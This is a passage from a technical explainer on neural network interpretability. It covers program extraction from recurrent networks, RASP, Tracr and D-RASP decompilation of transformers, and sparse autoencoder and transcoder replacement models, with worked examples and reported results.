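Normalisation can make an extracted program much easier to read. When the task is to sum the last five numbers, one version of the extracted program updates five variables with expressions such as $b-c-d-e+x+480$. In the normalised version, each variable takes the previous value of its neighbour, and the output is $a+b+c+d+e$.

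Binary addition shows the remaining steps. The network reads two numbers one digit at a time, starting from the lowest digit, and outputs the digits of their sum. It has two hidden numbers, and Michaud and colleagues found that its hidden vectors fall into four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. With invented coordinates, the corners might be

$$h = (0.3,\,0.1) + a\,(1.2,\,0.3) + b\,(0.4,\,1.1), \qquad a, b \in \{0,1\}$$

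so each cluster corresponds to a pair of bits. MIPS doesn't know which cluster should get which pair. It tries all $4! = 24$ labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Here $a$ turns out to be the output digit and $b$ the carry.

Next comes the transition table. Four clusters and four possible pairs of input digits $c$ and $d$ make 16 rows, and the network's own behaviour fills in the next cluster for each. The old output digit has no effect, and the rest depends only on how many of $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1:

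| $b+c+d$ | New output digit $a$ | New carry $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

For tables of bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists every case in which the result is 1. If the order of the inputs makes no difference, it also tries formulas based on their sum, and it keeps the shortest correct one. With clearer variable names, the result is equivalent to this:

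```python
def add(s, t):
    digit, carry, result = 0, 0, []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        digit, carry = carry ^ c ^ d, int(carry + c + d > 1)
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

For 3 + 1, the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first two steps each write 0 and carry 1, and the last writes 1, so the result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. This method is called a ripple-carry adder.

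When the hidden states encode integers, they lie on a grid that may be stretched, slanted and full of gaps. In one dimension, MIPS finds the grid from the distances between points. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2. If the update formula is linear, MIPS finds it by linear regression. Otherwise, it tries every expression of up to six symbols and checks each on 100 data points. The formulas still reflect the network's arbitrary encoding. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus what is left.

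### What MIPS could and could not translate

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when prompted to write a program from two example lists, with three attempts per task. It was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024 and has long since been surpassed. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, including binary addition and parity. GPT-4 Turbo was not given the networks, so the comparison is about writing programs from examples. The benchmark also excluded any task that the recurrent networks couldn't learn.

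MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, running minimum and maximum, balanced parentheses, and finding the most frequent number in a list. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise or strong nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers in the table, so no exact formula fits. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, although a person could still guess the rule from the table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stores information in continuous quantities, so there are no separate states to find.

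The number of states can also be a problem, though the MIPS paper doesn't list it as a cause. Trying every labelling is easy for two bits and feasible for three, which have 40,320 possibilities, but four bits have about 21 trillion. Network size matters less. MIPS reduced the network for addition modulo 3, which had 149 neurons in its update rule, to the formula $(a+b) \bmod 3$.

The benchmark counts a task as solved if the program gets the task right, whether or not it matches the network. The program and the network were both correct on sampled lists of 10 or 20 items, so they agree on lists like those, but only after rounding. The network for bitwise OR is linear, so it cannot compute OR exactly. Its reported loss, 0.0303, is what the rule $0.25 + 0.5(c+d)$ would give. That rule outputs 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 where the right answers are 0, 1 and 1, while the program outputs exact bits. In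 the terms of the previous section, the network and the program make the same decisions but are delta-equivalent only for $\delta$ of at least 0.25.

The Dafny proof for binary addition covers only the program, so it doesn't close this gap. The proof is also limited to ten-bit numbers. There are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, and running the network on all of them would show whether it agrees with the program at that length, but the MIPS procedure tests only samples.

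### Extraction with proofs about unlimited inputs

Later work has applied extraction to new kinds of input and for new purposes. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to networks whose inputs are real-valued vectors, for which an ordinary automaton would need infinitely many symbols. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's architecture and training to make extraction easier, because its goal is to produce an accurate automaton, not to explain an existing network.

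Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) give the strongest proofs so far in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent controllers that move over an unlimited grid of symbols, reading and rewriting one cell at a time, much like a Turing machine. The training data recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states. Controllers trained to add numbers of up to three digits later added 5,000-digit numbers. One such sum took over 50 million steps, all correct. Another controller, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate Turing machines, including five it had not seen in training.

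One of their extraction methods clusters hidden vectors that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. If a cluster's members lead to conflicting next states, the method halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again, so the grouping doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The other method trains a version of the controller whose hidden state is a set of probabilities over possible states, pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and extracts the most likely transitions.

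Papazov and colleagues then give eight proofs, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that extracted controllers carry out the intended algorithm on inputs of any length. Programs check the finite transition tables, and an induction argument extends the result to runs of unlimited length. The proofs imply that the extracted simulators correctly run every Turing machine that works on binary input.

These theorems concern the extracted controllers. To carry them over to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption about how the networks behave on runs that nobody has observed. For the probability version, the hidden state must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the state the extracted controller would be in, on every valid input and at every step. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when the hidden state is exact, and $\rho$ the largest rounding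 error in a score. The network then always takes the same action as the extracted controller if

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

Such an assumption can fail, as it does for the drifting parity network, whose error is tiny at first but grows with every step. The clustering method depends on a corresponding assumption, that no further run would change the extracted automaton. In one experiment, the automaton stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

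More testing can't replace the assumption in general. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a length such that, if they agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. They also built false controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input of the lengths used in training but stop too early on longer ones. The false adder has only 14 states, compared with the expert's 11.

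Language models can now do the translating themselves, at least in favourable cases. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python, and the programs matched the network in every game state tested. But Astra had written that network's weights without training, and had set only 4% of them. A network trained to play the same game uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, so success on the handwritten network is little evidence that the models could translate a trained one.

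Automata are also a less natural fit for transformers than for recurrent networks, because a transformer doesn't update one hidden state by the same rule at each step. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with a fixed modulus, they found no clear merging of states in its hidden layer. They saw a similar pattern in its attention weights, but how a transformer could build an algorithm out of such mergers is still an open question.

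## Rewriting a transformer as a program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposes describing transformers with a programming language, because automata suit them poorly. The same researchers extracted automata from recurrent networks with $L^*$. Their language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), has only operations that a transformer layer can carry out.

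### A language shaped like attention

Every value in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. A program starts with the sequences `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Elementwise* operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, treat each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

Two further operations do the work of an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of true and false, like an attention pattern. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values it selected. This program reverses a word:

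```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", position 0 selects position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and copies the "y" there. If a position selects several others, `aggregate` averages their values. To find what fraction of "banana" is the letter "a", a program selects every position and averages a sequence that is 1 at each "a" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.5. A third operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects. If each letter of "hello" selects all copies of itself, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

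RASP has no loops that run for longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions, because attention compares one query with one key. We can therefore use a RASP program to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a task.

### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a hand-designed attention head or MLP, and arranges these into layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream.

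One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the answer. The network has no layer normalisation.

Researchers can use compiled networks to test interpretability tools because the correct translation is known. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues made theirs less tidy by training a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The "x" network needed only about six of its 14 dimensions.

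They did the same to a network that sorts numbers. The squeezed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network stores each number's destination using a separate on-off switch for each possible position, while the squeezed one seems to store it as a single quantity. Although the training explicitly penalised departures from the original layer outputs, the source program no longer described exactly how the squeezed network worked internally.

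### Why the reverse direction is harder

Unlike a compiler, which can choose where to put each variable, a decompiler has to find variables that may share dimensions, in a network that may not contain a short program at all. The network's behaviour also doesn't determine which program to look for. Sun and Toneva, for example, wrote six different RASP programs for the permutation task described earlier.

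The first attempts used transformers compiled by Tracr instead of trained ones. Tracr can produce any number of programs with matching weights, and a second neural network can learn from these pairs to translate weights back into code. Baker tried this in a 2023 master's thesis at Cambridge. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a decompiler modelled on OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper.

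On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the exact source code 26% of the time, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the source. In one case it wrote "x if x > 0, else 0" where the source took the absolute value of x, but the two are equal when x is a count.

Thurnherr and Riesen list serious limits. Compiled weights are sparse and regular, whereas training produces dense weights with no visible order, so there is no evidence the decompiler would work on a trained network. The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile. The programs were only 5 to 12 lines long, but a person still needed some minutes to understand them.

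### Rewriting a trained transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues take transformers trained in the ordinary way and derive programs from their weights by algebra, instead of training a network to predict them. Their target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps `select` and `aggregate` but makes them work like real attention. A selector contains numerical scores instead of true or false values, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax.

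Take the first layer of a model like GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself. Let $t_i$ be a list of 0s with a single 1 marking which token is at position $i$, and $p_i$ a similar list marking the position. If the columns of $E$ are the token vectors and those of $P$ the position vectors, the residual stream starts as

$$x_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i$$

An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ scores position $j$ from position $i$ as

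$$(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j) = (E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,t_j + P\,p_j)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each becomes a selector:

| Query | Key | Matrix | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | $E^\top Q^\top K E$ | how strongly one token attends to another |
| token | position | $E^\top Q^\top K P$ | how strongly a token attends to a position |
| position | token | $P^\top Q^\top K E$ | how strongly a position attends to a token |
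| position | position | $P^\top Q^\top K P$ | how strongly one position attends to another |

A head that always attends to the previous position, for example, has large entries just off the diagonal of the last matrix and small entries in the others. A person can read these matrices because their rows and columns stand for tokens and positions, regardless of how many dimensions the residual stream has.

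The head's output splits in the same way, because a weighted average of vectors is a linear operation. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention weights, as before, and $V$ for the matrix that carries values to the output,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,V x_j = VE\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j + VP\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

The first sum is a weighted histogram of the tokens the head attended to, and the second is a weighted histogram of their positions. Both become new variables in the program. Later layers repeat the process with more variables, and a final set of matrices turns each variable into a contribution to the logits.

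Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that this program gives the same output as the transformer on every input that fits in the context window. The program represents each MLP as a single elementwise operation that takes all the earlier variables as input and computes the same function as the original MLP, so the theorem doesn't explain how the MLPs work internally.

### The condition on layer normalisation

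The theorem also requires layer normalisation to act linearly. Ordinarily it subtracts the mean from a vector $x$ and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The division stops us from treating the parts of $x$ separately. Ignoring the constants, layer normalisation turns both (1, −1) and (3, −3) into (1, −1). It also turns their sum, (4, −4), into (1, −1), although adding the two separate results gives (2, −2). The theorem assumes that some fixed scale can replace the division:

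$$\gamma'\,(x-\bar{x}) + \beta$$

Huang and colleagues justify this partly by citing *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni and colleagues, 2025), which reports that language models up to GPT-2 XL can be fine-tuned to work without the varying scale, with little loss of performance. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so an exact rewriting of the tuned model is exact only for that model, and its agreement with the original still has to be measured.

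Huang and colleagues do not fine-tune the models they decompile. They fit the fixed scales so that the output matches the original model's as closely as possible, and they count any disagreement against the program. The theorem's condition holds only approximately in trained models, so its guarantee is approximate even before any simplification.

### Why the exact program is enormous

Every variable can reach the next layer by staying in the residual stream or by passing through any of the heads. With four heads per layer, this multiplies the number of variables by five at each layer. Every head also needs a selector for each pair of variables, so the number of selectors grows with the square of the number of variables.

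According to Huang and colleagues' formula, the exact program for a transformer with four layers of four heads has 331,700 lines. They also try to split each MLP into functions of one variable, which are easier to interpret. This doubles the number of variables at each layer and brings the total to 16,201,616 lines. With the same split, the program for a one-layer network with four heads has 56 lines.

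### Cutting it down

The pruning method works on the network directly, without writing out the 16 million lines. It puts a gate on each connection, and closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training adjusts all the gates together, balancing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network against the number of gates left open. The method first prunes connections between whole components, then separate paths through them, and finally individual selectors.

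The next step replaces what is left with operations from a small library. A matrix might become "key equals query" or "key is one position before query", and an MLP might become "pass the input through" or "keep only the largest entry". The method accepts a replacement only if match accuracy stays high enough. It also pushes the numbers in the remaining matrices towards zeros and integers. In the published programs, the method replaced 34% of selectors, 30% of the final matrices and 19% of MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps.

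Match accuracy is a fairly strict measure here, because an input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every scored position. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if match accuracy is at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. The program can therefore disagree with the model on up to a tenth of the tested inputs, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how the short program behaves on any input.

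Even a tenth is not a firm limit, because the threshold for accepting a library matrix is relative to the accuracy after pruning. Two of the published programs have match accuracies of 80% and 86%. For the same tasks, networks with a different architecture gave programs that reach 97% and 92%.

### Finding the most frequent character

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer and four-layer networks to read a string of letters and output the most common one. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs both shrank to the same three lines, apart from special handling of the markers at the start and end of the string:

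```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selectors, so every position gets equal weight and `a1` is a histogram of the string. For "banana" plus its two markers, `a1` holds 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b". The second line multiplies each letter's share by a large constant to get its score. The third turns the scores into probabilities, so the answer is "a".

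The program for the one-layer network has a match accuracy of 99%. It was right on almost every test string, while the network was right on 98.4% of strings of 101 to 150 characters, so the network is probably wrong where the two disagree. As with the rounded parity network in the first section, the translation leaves out the original's mistakes.

As with the 2-SAT network, the program could match this network's answers just by solving the same task, without describing how the network works. Better evidence is that the answers barely changed when constants replaced almost everything else inside the network. The researchers trained ten such networks from different random starts and obtained seven different pruned graphs but only one program. D-RASP ignores which layer or head does a job, which removes some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in circuits.

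### Copying a list

Another network reads a list of distinct numbers and a separator, then writes the list out again. Its program, again without the rules for special markers, is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

The first two lines record, at each position, the token just before it. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has so far written 14, 23. The current token is 23, so `s2` selects a position whose previous token was 23. That position holds the 6 in the original list, so the network writes 6. After the final 9, the match leads to the separator instead of a number, and a constant that favours the end marker stops the output.

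Researchers call this mechanism an *induction head* and had already found it in language models. Here the method recovered it automatically, with a match accuracy of 94%. The mechanism works only because the numbers are distinct. If 23 appeared twice, `s2` would match two positions and mix the tokens that follow them.

A program can also cover all input lengths at once, which is hard for a circuit. A circuit for this task would work for only one input length, and one line of the program replaces all the connections the circuit would need from every position that might hold the right number.

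Brackets are another example of a rule that doesn't depend on length. One network tracks brackets nested at most four deep and says which symbols may come next. Its program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An opening bracket is allowed if

$$\text{share}_{\text{open}} - \text{share}_{\text{close}} < 4 \times \text{share}_{\text{start}}$$

Averages normally don't show how long the input is. The start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the averages with the marker's share of the input converts them back into counts.

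The method can also reveal differences between networks with similar accuracy. Huang and colleagues decompiled a network at two stages of one training run, on a copying task where single numbers can repeat but pairs cannot. Both versions copied almost perfectly. The earlier one matched the last two tokens using two separate selectors and added their scores. The later one used an MLP to combine three tokens into a single variable and matched on that.

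### Which networks decompiled

Huang and colleagues expected the success of decompilation to depend on *length generalisation*, the ability to handle inputs longer than those seen in training. They credit *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) with the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. If transformers generalise because they contain such programs, decompilation should find them.

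They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task they tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. The table shows how many tasks yielded a program:

| Tasks | Networks that generalised | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

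The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats.

Generalisation and decompilation are less consistently linked across repeated training runs. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 decompiled, but they were not the same 56. On one task, two networks decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but three did not decompile.

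### Does failure mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failures on networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on tangled heuristics that no short program can express. They accept that the method could also miss a short program that exists, but think this is uncommon.

Some of the researchers' checks support their explanations. The failed networks mostly stayed dense under pruning even with their normal layer normalisation, so the linearity condition can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also repeated the analysis, using only short inputs, on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs. Three still failed, with match accuracy near zero. The other three could now be decompiled, so their obstacle had been the declared domain, which included long inputs on which they behaved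 erratically.

The parity and addition networks are weak evidence either way. At training lengths, the parity network was right on 93.9% of inputs and the addition network on 50%, so neither had fully learned an algorithm that anyone could extract.

The five formal languages are harder to reconcile with their view. The networks were 100% accurate on all five at every length tested, but the method failed on each because it could not replace layer normalisation with a fixed scale. One of the languages tracks brackets nested up to three deep. The method extracted variants of the same short algorithm from the networks for depths 2, 4 and 12, and it would be odd if only the depth 3 network had no such algorithm. A network might use the division in layer normalisation as a step in a simple algorithm, and this method would not find that algorithm.

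There is a theoretical reason to expect decompilation to fail for one of the five languages. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP is exactly as expressive as C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, and earlier work suggests that C-RASP cannot express that language. The other four failures look more like limits of the method. A successful decompilation is therefore much more informative than a failed one, because a failure doesn't establish that the network has no simple description.

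### Language models

Huang and colleagues tested networks that each learned a single task, not language models. The largest had four layers and 256 dimensions. The method also assumes that the model adds a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most current language models encode position in other ways.

Layer normalisation may be an easier obstacle than size, if the results of Baroni and colleagues carry over to newer models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its exact rewriting would have more than 40 trillion variables. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all down, but it only helps if a small part of the network can reproduce the behaviour.

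Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model is a simple RASP program, because its training data includes so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, since induction heads work the same way as the copying program. Nobody has yet tested this by decompiling a language model. Replacing single attention heads with programs is a smaller task, and those programs may be simple enough for a solver to check.

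## Replacing a language model's layers with sparse components

The usual alternative to decompiling a whole language model is to keep the transformer's overall layout and replace some of its layers with components that people can interpret. The result is called a *replacement model*. The new components are still neural networks, but only a few of their many units are active on any one token, and researchers can often work out what each active unit represents.

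### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ of activity from one point in the network and re-expresses it using far more features than $x$ has dimensions:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that this feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

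$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training can reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction by making the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ longer and the strengths smaller. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of image generators, prevents this by rescaling every column to length 1 after each training step.

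The three features from the first section are stored as arrows 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and these arrows can serve as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns. An input that contains only the first feature then gives match scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the first arrow exactly. If the first two features occur together, each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the reconstruction points in the right direction but has half the correct length, and the missing half is the reconstruction error.

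A sparse autoencoder replaces the activations at one point in a model with an approximation. It needs the original activations as input, so the model's own layers must still compute them. The autoencoder can therefore show what a layer represents, but not how the layer computes it.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* has the same form but a different target. Its input $x$ is the input to an MLP layer, and it learns to predict the layer's output:

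$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i z_i$$

A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. Each feature responds to one direction in the input and adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, which makes the links between features easy to compute. If feature $s$ has decoder vector $d_s$ and a feature $t$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$, then $s$ contributes $z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to the input of $t$ directly through the stream. With sparse autoencoders, a whole MLP lies between the two features, and a feature that spreads over many neurons is hard to trace through it. Transcoders seem to be no less accurate than sparse autoencoders. When Mazur and colleagues trained both at six places in an image model, the transcoders were as accurate or slightly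 more accurate at the same number of active features.

The weight $d_s \cdot e_t$ is the same for every prompt, so in principle a table of these weights would describe how the features interact through the stream on all inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found such tables hard to use. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, they report large weights between features that are never active together on ordinary text. Those weights have no effect on such text, but a guarantee about all inputs would have to account for them.

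### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and adds to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the MLP there. The feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the reconstructions $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

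JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. The training loss adds up over all layers:

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of active features. A cross-layer transcoder replaces all of a model's MLPs together.

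Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter, because models often repeat a computation over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps that the original model takes. Suppose layer 1 recognises "Copenhagen" and adds a "Denmark" vector to the stream, and layer 2 responds to that vector by adding "Danish". A single cross-layer feature could respond to "Copenhagen" and add both vectors. The outputs would match, and the sparsity penalty would be lower for one active feature than for two. But if we delete "Denmark" between the layers, the original no longer adds "Danish", while the stand-in still does. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar loss in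 an example where per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph does not.

### Building a replacement model

The construction in *Circuit Tracing* has four steps:

1. Run the original on a large body of text, recording the residual stream and the MLP output at every layer.
2. Train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the recorded outputs.
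3. Run the model on new text with its attention and normalisation unchanged, but use $\hat{y}^\ell$ in place of each MLP's output.
4. Compute the features at each layer from the altered model's own residual stream, not from the recorded one.

The result is the *global* replacement model, which runs on any text without the original's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this approach on a small 18-layer language model. The replacement had ten million features, with an average of 88 active per token. They kept only test prompts where the original chose the correct next token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The replacement chose the same token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

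That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so they also build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its layer normalisation, and the output of every MLP. They then hold the patterns and scaling factors fixed, and correct each reconstruction by the amount it missed:

$$\hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell, \qquad \varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \ \text{ on this prompt}$$

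The *error terms* $\varepsilon^\ell$ are constant vectors, one for each layer and token. Adding them makes every internal vector and output score equal the original's, apart from rounding. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* draws the same distinction between a full replacement, which replaces the MLP outputs, and a local one, which preserves them.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors also makes the direct effects between features linear. The input to any feature is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. Researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph* and prune it to the part that most affects the answer.

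### Why the local match is not evidence

The local version matches the original model on its prompt by construction, because it adds a fixed error term that corrects the stand-in's output there. Suppose an MLP outputs $x^2$ and its stand-in outputs $2x$. At $x = 3$ the MLP gives 9 and the stand-in gives 6, so the error term is 3. The local version computes $2x + 3$, which is correct at 3 but gives 11 instead of 16 at $x = 4$. A stand-in that always outputs 0 would match equally well at 3, with an error term of 9. Even an untrained stand-in would match, so the match is not evidence that the stand-in is good or that the two models agree on any other prompt.

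Changing something in both models and comparing the effects gives better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found reasonable agreement one layer after the change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries of features made predictions of the effects' size less accurate. The graphs were better at showing which features matter. Their estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

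Copying the attention patterns leaves part of the computation unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The copying program in the previous section makes this induction mechanism explicit. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases their graphs are essentially useless because they don't explain the attention patterns.

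Error terms also leave a gap because they have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from. On a different prompt, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer through features to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. Finding out what the error terms contain requires separate tests.

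Mazur and colleagues measured how much a local graph improves on simpler ways of choosing which features to suppress. The image generator they studied, FLUX.1[schnell], tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. On eight prompts that ask for unusual colours, strongly suppressing one "red" feature gave the requested colour in 56% of images. Also suppressing three features chosen from the graph raised this to 82%, while choosing the three that were most often active alongside the red feature raised it to 77%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's choices destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the other method.

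### How much of the original survives

*Pretraining compute recovered* measures the damage from a replacement in terms of training compute. If training the original model took compute $C$, and it reached the replacement model's prediction loss after compute $C'$, the compute recovered is $C'/C$. Models improve slowly late in training, so a modest rise in loss can mean losing most of the compute. For example, if loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, a replacement with 12% higher loss would recover only about 10% of the compute.

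The usual baseline is the 2024 GPT-4 experiment from the first section, which altered only one layer and recovered about 10%. More recent replacements cover many more layers, but the researchers measured agreement in other ways, so there is no direct way to tell how far they have improved on that figure:

| Original | What the stand-ins cover | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model (2025) | Every MLP | Same next token on 50% of filtered prompts |
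| FLUX.1[schnell], image generator (2026) | 32 MLPs, in 16 of 57 blocks | Cosine similarity of 0.78 between final outputs |
| Leela Chess Zero (2026) | Every MLP and attention layer | Error below 30% in each layer, scored separately |

For the image generator, Mazur and colleagues swapped in all 32 transcoders at once, with no error terms. On 512 prompts, they compared the resulting *latents*, the compressed images that a decoder turns into pixels, with those of the original model. The cosine similarity was 0.78, which means that even after the best rescaling, the replacement's latent misses about 39% of the original's squared length. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Most of the generator, including all its attention layers, was unchanged.

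Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, covered more of their model. They studied a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and trained stand-ins for its attention layers as well as its MLPs. Each feature in an attention stand-in has its own attention pattern $A$ and moves a single number,

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

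which then scales one fixed output vector. Each stand-in has 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square of the board. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features scored 4.15 on average, attention features 3.73, and the original's neurons 2.05.

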